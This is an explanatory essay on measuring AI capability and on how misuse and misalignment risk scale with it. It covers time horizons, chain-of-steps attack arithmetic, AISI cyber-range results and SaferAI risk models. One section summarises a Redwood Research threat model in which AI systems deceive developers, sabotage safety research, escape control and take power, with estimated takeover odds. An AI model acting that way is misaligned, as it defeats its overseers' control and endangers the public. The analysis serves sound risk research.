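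Psychologists have two ways to avoid depending on the link so heavily. The **Rasch model** gives every question the same slope:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b.

Here θ is ability and b is the question's difficulty. Raising θ by 1 adds 1 to the left-hand side whatever b is, so it multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every question. This gives ability a common unit across questions. If questions have different slopes, the same increase in θ multiplies the odds by different amounts and the common unit is lost. Researchers must therefore find questions that share a slope. Even then, the unit measures only ability to answer questions, so the second hop remains.

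**Mokken scaling** drops the assumption of a common shape and assumes little more than that success becomes more likely as ability rises. Almost any sensible benchmark could qualify, but the method produces only an ordering. Lewis thinks most indices, including Epoch's, fall between these options and have some of the faults of each.

Lewis also relays a puzzle from Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement. Suppose every question had a sharp ability threshold, so that all models above it succeed and all below it fail. We could then tell that a model that passes ten questions is better than one that passes nine, but not by how much. The intervals in a Rasch scale come entirely from the randomness in models' answers, so they disappear when the questions discriminate perfectly. Lewis isn't sure the puzzle is fatal, because a success rate carries more information than a pass or a fail.

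### The time horizon

METR's time horizon seems to avoid all this, because minutes have a true zero and an hour is twice half an hour. The formula is

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

As in the index, σ is the logistic curve. The task takes a skilled person time t, and h is the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula reduces to h / (h + t), so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

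This has the same form as the index's formula, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. The horizon h is therefore exponential in the fitted ability.

Suppose a hypothetical suite has ten tasks, which take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and each model solves every task up to some length, its horizon, and none beyond. Going from 50% to 60% adds 16 minutes to the horizon (from 16 to 32), while going from 80% to 90% adds 128 (from 128 to 256). The horizon doubles with each additional task solved, so it grows exponentially with the raw score. Lewis estimates that in METR's real suite, one doubling corresponds to about six percentage points.

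*How to game the METR plot* goes too far in arguing that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic assumption. The logistic formula turns steady gains in score into exponential gains in time horizon, but it would fit just as well if models had stopped improving, so the steady gains are an empirical finding, not a result of the formula.

Lewis uses two versions of Anthropic's Claude to test the idea that capability is proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute step would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-3.5's horizon at about 30 seconds, about nine doublings below Opus 4.5,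 so on this scale the step would be about a seventh of the progress from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5.

The 719-minute estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's record. Near-perfect scores on short tasks allowed a steeper fitted curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Using only METR's private tasks gave 7 hours 11 minutes. But Lewis's point doesn't depend on this pair of models, because whenever a quantity more than doubles in one step, that step is larger than all earlier growth combined.

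The conclusion is hard to believe as a claim about how clever the models are, but it might be true as a claim about risk. If the harmful jobs take about 12 hours, a model that can do 12-hour jobs could add more danger than all its predecessors.

### Replies, and the example of the thermometer

Epoch AI says its index is linear in a useful sense, in that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things we care about need not be linear in the index. The index has a mixed record by this standard. Epoch's original paper estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many people were more impressed by the earlier advance. The paper's explanations were that more models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that data on the older models were sparse.

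Lewis argues that the index and the time horizon give essentially the same graph with the vertical axis relabelled. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* supports this, finding an R² above 0.99 between the logarithm of the horizon and a similar index that Anthropic calculates, though it uses values read off a published chart.

If the index and the horizon measure the same capability, "risk is linear in capability" has at least two incompatible meanings. Suppose five index points double the horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch launched the index. Going from 150 to 170 then adds as much risk as going from 130 to 150 if risk is linear in the index, but 16 times as much if it is linear in the horizon.

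Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

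METR doesn't claim that the time horizon is a general unit of capability, and it warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation (METR, 2026). A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to sort out. METR still defends the long-run trend, because errors of a factor of two matter less when horizons range over several orders of magnitude.

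The history of temperature gives some hope for a real unit. Early thermometers, like benchmarks, worked only over a limited range, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils. They also disagreed, because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly as it warms. Scientists slowly arrived at a good scale by improving theory and instruments together. Lewis thinks AI has further to go, because the thermometers roughly agreed, whereas AI progress looks linear on some measures and exponential on others, and there are few fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water, to check the measures against.

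A commenter on his post doubted that even kelvins are the one correct scale, because cooling something by a degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. The commenter wrote that engineers choose the outcome they need and look for physical measurements that predict it. That approach suits Vaintrob's question, where the outcome is risk and the unit has to come from how harm happens.

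### Units fixed from outside

The attacker's cost is the most direct measure for misuse. In an invented example, criminals have $1 million to spend, each attack does $200,000 of damage, and AI repeatedly halves the cost of an attack.

| Cost per attack | Money saved per attack | Halvings | Attacks per $1 million | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | 0 | 10 | $2 million |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 | 20 | $4 million |
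| $25,000 | $75,000 | 2 | 40 | $8 million |
| $12,500 | $87,500 | 3 | 80 | $16 million |

Damage is exactly linear in the number of attacks per $1 million, but exponential in the number of times the cost per attack halves. It also rises ever more steeply with the money saved per attack. The first $50,000 saved adds $2 million in damage, while the last $12,500 adds $8 million. All three scales are reasonable ways to express how much AI helps the attacker. The linear relationship also holds only while the fixed budget limits the number of attacks. If the criminals ran out of targets after 40 attacks, further savings would add no damage.

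**Human hours saved** would suit harms limited mainly by skilled labour. If each attack takes 1,000 hours of expert work and nothing else is scarce, every 1,000 hours that AI supplies allows one more attack. The time horizon is also in hours, but it measures the length of a single task rather than the total work done. It also varies with the type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's code, so a task's length in hours depends on who does it.

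*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than benchmarks imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, a harm that is linear in hours of real work saved would not be linear in the published horizon.

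**Research speed-up** fits Vaintrob's first candidate set, the capabilities needed for AI R&D. It doesn't require a scale for the size of a result, because "twice as fast" can mean reaching the same result in half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

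The speed-up, however, grows faster than linearly with the share of work that AI can do. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the pace, automating three-quarters quadruples it, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, so judgement may be part of the work left to people. To work out the speed-up from time horizons, researchers would also need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. METR says this requires much richer data, such as screen recordings.

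**Money** is the measure Lewis finds least bad, because people care about it directly. METR has proposed one version, the expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which spending on AI and spending on people buy the same improvement. Below that budget, AI is cheaper.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, but called the figure very uncertain. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

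A dollar is the same size at every point on the scale, so evidence could refute the claim that "each extra $1,000 of expenditure horizon adds the same expected harm". But expenditure horizon also depends on wages and computing prices, and cheaper chips could raise it without any change in what the model can do. Using a monetary unit also doesn't make trends safe to extrapolate. Another commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

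Averaging several capabilities also requires a common unit. Researchers might measure hacking in attacks per $1 million and AI R&D in research speed-up, but they need a conversion rate to combine the two. If they base that rate on the expected harm from each capability, which is the obvious choice, the average is linear in risk by definition, as B was, and the claim is empty again. To avoid this, they would have to set the rate on some other basis, such as how many dollars each capability saves its user, before they look at the harm.

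## Would risk grow steadily, or in jumps?

Whether risk grows steadily or in jumps is an empirical question once researchers have chosen a unit of capability that isn't defined by harm. The answer depends on how many steps a threat has and how far apart the skill levels required for different threats are. The simple cases below are reconstructed from elementary probability, with invented numbers, to help interpret the real data, which so far come mostly from hacking tests.

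### A chain of steps

If an attack has n independent steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each one with probability p, the model completes the whole attack with probability p^n.

With ten steps, increasing p from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the chance of completing the attack from 11% to 35%. Increasing p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it to 90%, so a slightly smaller increase in p produces more than twice the gain. At p = 0.5, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

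| Chance of success at each step | All ten steps | All ten, with one retry per step | Five steps, while a person does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 66% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 90% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% |

Retries and human help make the curve rise earlier, as the table shows. Repeating the whole attempt also raises the chance of success. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts, each with an 11% chance, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The 90% figure is the relevant one for a group that needs only one success, such as one trying to start a pandemic. For ordinary crime, where damage is proportional to the number of successful attacks, the chance per attempt matters more.

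Steps usually differ in difficulty, and then the hardest one has the most effect on whether the attack succeeds. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 2% of the time, the attack succeeds 1.8% of the time. Perfecting the nine easy steps raises the attack's success rate only to 2%, while raising the hard step to 50% brings it to 46%.

Biology may look like this at present. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes a study in which non-experts wrote a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing multistage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better.

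How suddenly a chain's success rate appears to rise still depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On the log-odds scale of the Rasch model, the step from 0.9 to 0.99 in per-step success is about three times as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. The ten-step attack's success rate rises nearly linearly over both steps, by roughly 25 to 30 percentage points per unit of log-odds. Below 0.8 the curve is much flatter, so even on this scale the attack's success rate stays low over a long range before it rises.

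### From one threshold to many

Some threats may depend on a single level of skill, below which the attack always fails and above which it always works. Risk is then zero up to the threshold and constant beyond it. (The capability thresholds in developers' policies are a separate matter.)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, defines a model's measured ability as the probability that its underlying score exceeds a threshold. If the score rises smoothly with model size and doesn't vary between attempts, measured ability jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size. If the score does vary, the rise is more gradual. With a standard deviation of 5 points between attempts, moving the average score from 10 points below the threshold to 10 above raises success from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same increase raises success only from 31% to 69%.

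Thresholds also differ between actors. In the CSIS paper's analogy, a "gate" is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and a "ladder" is what the actor can use to reach it. A state laboratory already has most of what it needs, while a novice has little, so the same model can make the harm feasible for the laboratory and still leave the novice far short.

Adding up many such threats gives

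R(c) = H × F(c).

Here c is capability, H is the yearly harm if every threat is feasible, and F(c) is the share of that harm from threats with thresholds at or below c. Risk is linear in c only if the thresholds, weighted by harm, are evenly spread.

The table shows three invented baskets, each containing ten threats that together do $1 billion of harm a year. In the evenly spread basket, the thresholds are at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and each threat does $100 million of harm. The bunched basket has the same harms, but six of its thresholds lie between 60 and 70, with the others at 15, 35, 85 and 95. The last basket has evenly spread thresholds again, but the threat at 75 does $820 million of harm and the other nine do $20 million each.

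| Capability | Evenly spread | Bunched | One dominant threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| 40 | $400 million | $200 million | $80 million |
| 60 | $600 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| 70 | $700 million | $800 million | $140 million |
| 80 | $800 million | $800 million | $960 million |
| 100 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

Even in the first basket, risk rises in small steps, which shrink as the number of threats grows. If ten thresholds fall at random along the scale, each tenth of the scale will contain one on average, but some tenths will contain none and others two or three. With 1,000 thresholds, each tenth will contain about 100, give or take ten.

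Whether risk grows steadily or in jumps depends on how many threats account for a large share of the harm. The formula that Sha and Zhao used to count independent signals in benchmark scores can also count these threats, if each threat's share of the harm replaces each component's share of the variation. It gives about 1.5 for the basket with one dominant threat. So if one of ten threats is a pandemic and the rest are frauds, the total risk can grow almost in a single jump.

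Thresholds will cluster if several threats share a bottleneck. If six kinds of attack all require a model that can work unsupervised for a whole day, they become feasible at about the same time. This creates a conflict between the two halves of Vaintrob's question, narrowness and linear growth. A shared bottleneck makes a narrow set possible, because one skill then predicts six threats, but it also makes risk jump when models acquire that skill. Differences between attackers and between targets make risk grow more steadily, because they spread out the thresholds for a single skill.

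### Results from simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the best public data on chains of steps. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten.

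Completing half the steps therefore achieved far less than half the outcome. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each, which is a sensible way to track progress. But the attack's objective is to steal data from a protected internal database, and an intruder who stops halfway may have some passwords, which could be worth something, but doesn't have the data.

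These results also allow a rough check of the p^n formula. If Opus 4.6 had the same chance of success at every step and stopped at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would mean a success rate of about 95% per step, and it should have finished about 22% of its runs. It finished none of ten. For the first version of Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives about 98% per step and 46% of runs finished, but it actually finished 30%. Ten runs per model are too few to reject the formula, but a few much harder steps late in the chain would produce shortfalls like these. The models also didn't have to stop at their first failure. They could keep trying until they had used up their budget of tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write. AISI found that they were still making progress at 100 million tokens, so a bigger budget might have turned some partial attacks into complete ones.

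Tests of separate skills showed the change less clearly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had never finished The Last Ones, but The Decoder reports that it scored 52.4% on isolated expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

The contrast was even sharper on a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Yet Sol was close behind on tests of single skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. If an attack takes ten steps and each has an 85% chance of success, the whole attack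 succeeds only about 20% of the time, so gaps of this size could in principle produce a large difference in how often complete attacks succeed.

This comparison is only suggestive. Irregular and AISI used different tests, and scores near 100% don't show how much better the stronger model is. A jump from one release to the next also doesn't prove that the risk curve is steep, because the two models may differ greatly in capability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, but AISI could not yet say whether this was an isolated break or a faster trend.

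Succeeding on the range is also easier than causing harm in the real world. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Evading detection, the skill that matters most against a watchful defender, may be the next bottleneck. Irregular's evasion score rose only from 51% for Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra.

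Some real networks are better defended than others, which makes a sudden change across all of them less likely. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. In the formula, F has risen above zero for this kind of attack but is well below one. Drawing the curve would require estimates of that share for successive models, and nobody has published them.

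### Misaligned AI

For Vaintrob's first candidate set, the capabilities needed for AI R&D, the evidence is one researcher's judgement. Redwood Research studies how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned. Its *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* considers what it calls egregious misalignment, in which AI systems deceive their developers and work against them.

The post gives three reasons why the risk grows. More capable AIs are more likely to be egregiously misaligned, partly because they can do more reasoning that people can't read, and partly because developers may train them in ways that encourage misalignment. Companies will also use them more, give them more freedom, and check them less. And more capable AIs are better at quietly sabotaging safety research, escaping their developer's control, and taking power once they have escaped.

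These factors multiply because a catastrophe of this kind needs a misaligned system with both the opportunity and the skill to cause it. If each of the three factors doubled whenever capability doubled, risk would rise eightfold with each doubling. The post doesn't give a formula, but it predicts that risk will increase rapidly around the point where AI can replace large fractions of human intellectual work.

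It also estimates that an AI system making AI R&D three times as fast would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% at ten times as fast, and to 25% for systems just able to automate AI R&D completely. All three estimates assume that the company makes no specific effort against misalignment that isn't obvious, though it still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons.

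If the risk is zero when AI gives no speed-up (1x), it rises by 0.125 percentage points for each additional 1x of speed-up until 3x. Between 3x and 10x, it rises by 0.68 points per additional 1x, about five times as steeply. Any risk above zero at 1x would make the first slope shallower and the contrast greater. The slope after 10x depends on the speed-up from full automation, which the post doesn't give. The slope would stay the same if that speed-up were about 40x, and roughly triple if it were 20x.

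The post describes these guesses as very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. Vaintrob's question is about how risk grows when propensities and access stay fixed, but the guesses let both change. They include a rising chance of misalignment, which is a change in propensity, and wider use, which is a change in access. Only the growing skill at sabotage, escape and takeover belongs on Vaintrob's curve, so that curve may be less steep than the guesses suggest. The steeper curve is still the useful one for forecasting, because companies won't hold access fixed as their models improve.

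### What could smooth the curve

New capabilities take time to reach the people who would misuse them. The strongest models are closed, with safeguards and monitoring. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, also reports AISI's point that an attacker would still have to get into a network and avoid or outpace its defenders. If criminals learned to use a new skill at an even rate over ten months, a sudden jump in capability would lead to a steady rise in harm.

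This smooths risk over time rather than against capability, and access can also widen suddenly. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run it without the original safeguards. Haigh, citing AISI, put the lag between frontier and open-weight models at four to six months, and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks defenders with access to the best closed models can use this lag to prepare.

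Defenders can raise the thresholds by preparing. In the bunched basket, capability rising from 60 to 70 adds $600 million of harm a year. If defenders used the window to raise three of the six thresholds by 20 points, the same rise would add $300 million. Faster recovery can also reduce the damage from attacks that succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days, according to CSIS.

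But defenders don't all adapt at the same speed. The National Cyber Security Centre advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours, but some organisations still run systems they can't fix or even monitor. Those organisations' thresholds will stay where they are while models improve.

### Are the jumps an effect of scoring?

A different argument for smoothness is that jumps in ability come from how researchers score models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small language models but present in large ones, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that discontinuous or nonlinear scoring can create the appearance of emergence.

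Their argument uses the same arithmetic as the chain of steps. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit sum and gets credit only if every digit is right. If the chance p of getting each digit right rises steadily, the score for whole answers follows p^10 and seems to rise suddenly. Counting correct digits instead gives a gradual curve. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in addition problems, and that other scientists thought the work did not fully rule out emergence.

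Later experiments partly support the doubters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, used two multiple-choice exams to test copies of models saved during training. It measured accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. All three improved only after the model's prediction loss had fallen below a certain level, so the threshold remained even with continuous scoring.

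*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add, starting each run from a different random point. The models' scores clustered into a good group and a bad group, even on a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token. An average over many runs could therefore rise smoothly although each model, including the one a developer releases, either has the skill or lacks it.

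According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. They don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the mechanism inside a model.

The argument about scoring matters less for risk than for the science of learning, because many harms are themselves all-or-nothing. A gang that completes nine of the ten steps in a ransom attack collects no ransom. An exact-match score may exaggerate how suddenly a model learned to add, but a score for complete attacks measures what the victim cares about. Smooth measures are still useful, because testers can watch the success rate per step rise before any complete attack succeeds.

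However, forecasting from that rate requires measuring it very precisely. If an attack has 32 independent steps, success rates of 95%, 97% and 99% per step imply that 19%, 38% and 72% of attempts complete the attack. A measurement error of two percentage points can therefore double the forecast.

### When a straight line is good enough

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. For the ten-step attack, a line drawn between p = 0.90 and p = 0.92 is wrong by only 0.2 percentage points in the middle, while a line from 0.80 to 0.99 is wrong by about 18. Halving the range cuts the error to roughly a quarter. Shortening the range doesn't help with a sharp threshold, because a short range either misses the jump or contains all of it.

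Over longer ranges of capability, a straight line is a reasonable model for the combined risk from many varied threats, if none of them dominates. Cybercrime against ordinary companies is a plausible example, because there are thousands of possible targets with different defences and the damage from each is limited. Biological catastrophe is a poor example, because a few scenarios carry most of the expected harm and may share the same laboratory bottleneck. A line fitted to total harm over the next few years could mostly reflect cybercrime and be of almost no use for predicting the larger danger of biological catastrophe.

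A straight line is most misleading when used to extrapolate. The bunched basket does $100 million of harm at a capability of 20 and $200 million at 60. A line through those values predicts $225 million at 70, but the true figure is $800 million. Similarly, extending the line through the Redwood guesses from 1x through 3x gives a risk of 1.1% at 10x, where the guess is 5%. After a jump, a line overestimates harm instead. A line through the bunched basket's values at 60 and 70 predicts $1.4 billion at 80, but harm stays at $800 million.

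Vaintrob's plan is to mark rough milestones and guess the risk at each, which doesn't require risk to grow linearly with capability. The milestones would be most useful on either side of a suspected bottleneck, such as the point at which models can evade a security team, because linear interpolation between distant milestones would be least accurate there.

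## How are test scores turned into estimates of harm?

To estimate the risk at each of Vaintrob's milestones, an analyst has to convert a test score into an amount of harm. SaferAI published a six-step method for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into factors, estimates the risk without AI, picks key risk indicators, works out how the factors change with the indicators, and combines the results.

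Similar methods are common in nuclear power and aviation, where regulators can limit the risk itself. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing must be rarer than one per billion flight hours. AI developers' thresholds mostly limit capability instead.

### From a scenario to a sum of money

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues started from categories that allow 560 combinations. They favour those that are realistic, have often happened before, and give AI a way to help. This leaves out most new kinds of attack. They think that is defensible for a forecast of about a year, because such attacks will probably cause little of the harm in that time.

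Each scenario has four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success depends on several tactics, such as getting into a network and then stealing data from it. If the attacker needs all of them, the model multiplies their probabilities. If the attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work, the stage fails only when every route fails. Two independent routes that work 10% and 20% of the time give a 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, chance of success.

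Small steps are easier to match to a benchmark, but too much detail can make the estimate worse. An expert estimating how often criminals get into a network can draw on experience of every route, including ones that a list of specific techniques would miss.

The analyst estimates the risk without AI from incident reports, case histories and crime statistics, and an expert then reviews the figures. Murray and colleagues tested how carefully one reviewer was reading by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that he was paying attention but doesn't establish that the other nine were right.

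The table works through an invented ransomware scenario.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiple | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 14.7% |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 32.7% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 37.9% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 14.7% |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **about $34.6 million** | **3.46** | **100%** |

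No factor rises by more than 60%, but the damage more than triples because the gains multiply. Adding the four percentage gains would have given only $25 million. The last column divides the growth among the factors in proportion to the logarithms of their multiples, as SaferAI's study of cyberattacks does.

### From a score to a factor

Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as indicators rather than uplift studies, which are expensive and go out of date with each new model. They look for benchmarks that researchers trust, that resemble the step in question, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

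To link a benchmark to a factor, researchers rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, experts imagine a model that reliably solves it and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware. For five tasks of increasing difficulty, the estimates might be 5%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 15%. Joining these points gives a curve that relates benchmark results to the chance of success.

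SaferAI tried this on a small scale in an earlier study. It asked experts to map results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, to a single factor in a risk model.

Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the truth lies between those two extremes. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The ranges matter because multiplying best guesses can give a misleading total. Suppose the chance of success without AI in the ransomware scenario is equally likely to be 2%, 5% or 14%. Using the middle value gives damage of $10 million a year, but the mean is 7%, so the expected damage is $14 million a year.

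Monte Carlo simulation combines the uncertainty in all the factors. In each round, a computer picks a plausible value for each factor, taking every value from the same expert, and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many times produces a range of totals.

Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 5% chance of success and another expects 300 with a 15% chance, and each success costs $1 million. Their totals are $5 million and $45 million, which average $25 million. Averaging each factor first would give 200 attempts at 10%, or $20 million. This figure is lower because averaging the factors separately ignores that the second expert was more pessimistic about both.

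### What the cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't adapt. Vaintrob's question also holds access and defences fixed, so the results describe the relevant kind of curve.

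The study uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws. In October 2025, the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The study compares three cases: no useful AI, AI at that level, and AI that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

The attackers' levels in the table run from 1, an amateur, to 5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

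| Attacker's level | Attack | Target | Change in expected harm with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diverting invoice payments through phishing | Small firms and regional banks | Largest rise |
| 2 | Stealing data and demanding money | Small organisations with sensitive data | Rise |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium firms | Rise |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Rise |
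| 3 | Ransomware | Small and medium firms | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware | Large firms | Fall |
| 4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity company | Rise |
| 4 | Sabotage | Major electricity company | Rise |
| 5 | Espionage | Large defence contractor | Fall |

The two falls are partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for these scenarios, and their ranges were sometimes much narrower than those in the no-AI figures. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack without AI has a 90% chance of causing $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of causing $20 million. The mean is $2.9 million. If a simulated expert estimates the damage with AI at between $0.9 million and $1.3 million, the mean falls to about $1.1 million, even though the typical attack does more damage. The simulated experts' responses also suggested that current AI tools might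 mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

None of the four factors explained the growth in harm across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed partly to the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. Murray and colleagues also compared the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate. Five had more influence than the others: getting into a system, running malicious code, gaining wider permissions, moving between machines, and doing the final damage. But the pattern varied between scenarios, and in some, AI appeared to make getting in slightly harder.

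Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium firms. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates, covering ten factors with five benchmark tasks for each, and give ranges and reasons, over weeks or months.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement about these quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate for one factor was a third of its value without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range had a mean of 0.38 and ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another,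 so some experts were probably overconfident.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts by answering as five invented specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the human estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts alone, so their totals may be much too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

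### A shared threshold for hacking

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to look for a minimum threshold that all developers could share. It multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, for each of several kinds of attack, and subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. It then multiplies the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the AI model through a public interface, lower when only vetted users can, and possibly higher when anyone can download its weights.

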